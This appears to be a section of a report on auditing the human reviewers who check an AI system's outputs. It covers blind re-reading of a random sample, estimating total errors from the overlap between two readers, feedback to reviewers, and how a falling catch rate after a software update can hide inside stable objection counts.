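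### Re-reading a sample blind

Blind re-reading can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The organisation picks 5% of the outputs at random, and a second person does each task from the source material without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. A third person compares the results. If the second reading takes nine minutes per output and the comparison takes three, the 500 sampled outputs take 100 hours, which adds 10% to the review time.

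Removing errors this way takes a lot of time. The sample contains about ten errors, and a first reviewer who catches 70% of them finds seven. A second reader who also catches 70%, and whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's, finds about two of the remaining three. If the first reviewer catches only 40%, the same second reader finds about four of the remaining six. Each error the second reader finds therefore takes roughly 25 to 50 hours, compared with 7 to 12.5 hours in the ordinary review.

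Its value lies in estimating how many errors there are. If the first reviewer finds a errors in the sample, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, an estimate of the total is

a × b / m

If two readers each find seven errors and five are the same, the estimated total is 7 × 7 / 5, or about ten. This formula assumes that the readers' misses are independent. If each reader catches 70% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the estimate would be about 15% too low.

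Ten errors are also too few for one month's sample to be reliable. Even if the second reader found every error, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from about 110 to 360 errors per 10,000 outputs. Five months of samples would yield about 50 real errors, enough to check whether the catch rate on planted errors was realistic. In the meantime, reviewers get regular practice without AI and a record of how well they do alone.

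### Feeding results back and watching for change

Reviewers can learn of a missed planted error within minutes, and of a miss found through the blind sample within days. In laboratory search tasks, constant feedback made people less willing to report rare targets, so it may be better to tell reviewers about their misses and false alarms than to confirm every correct approval. Nobody has compared the two approaches for AI outputs.

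Individual reviewers' scores would usually be unreliable. If ten reviewers share 200 planted errors, each sees 20, and someone who catches 14 could have a true catch rate from 48 to 85%. Radiologists' experience with peer review also suggests that people report mistakes less freely when the results count against them. Reporting results for the whole group and discussing cases without names avoids both problems.

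Some faults are visible only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the reviewer who corrects a single output from the people who monitor the system over weeks and can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Those people need to know how often reviewers object, to which kinds of output, and how the rate changes after a software update.

The rate of objection can also mislead managers. In the example, reviewers who catch 70% of errors and wrongly object to 2% of correct outputs raise 336 objections a month and miss 60 errors. Suppose an update doubles the AI's errors to 400, while reviewers who have come to trust it now catch only 40%. They would raise 160 sound objections and 192 mistaken ones, or 352 in total, and miss 240 errors. The change from 336 to 352 is well within the usual monthly variation, so a manager who followed only that figure would see nothing wrong. Planted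 errors would reveal the fall in the catch rate, and the blind samples would in time reveal the rise in the AI's errors.
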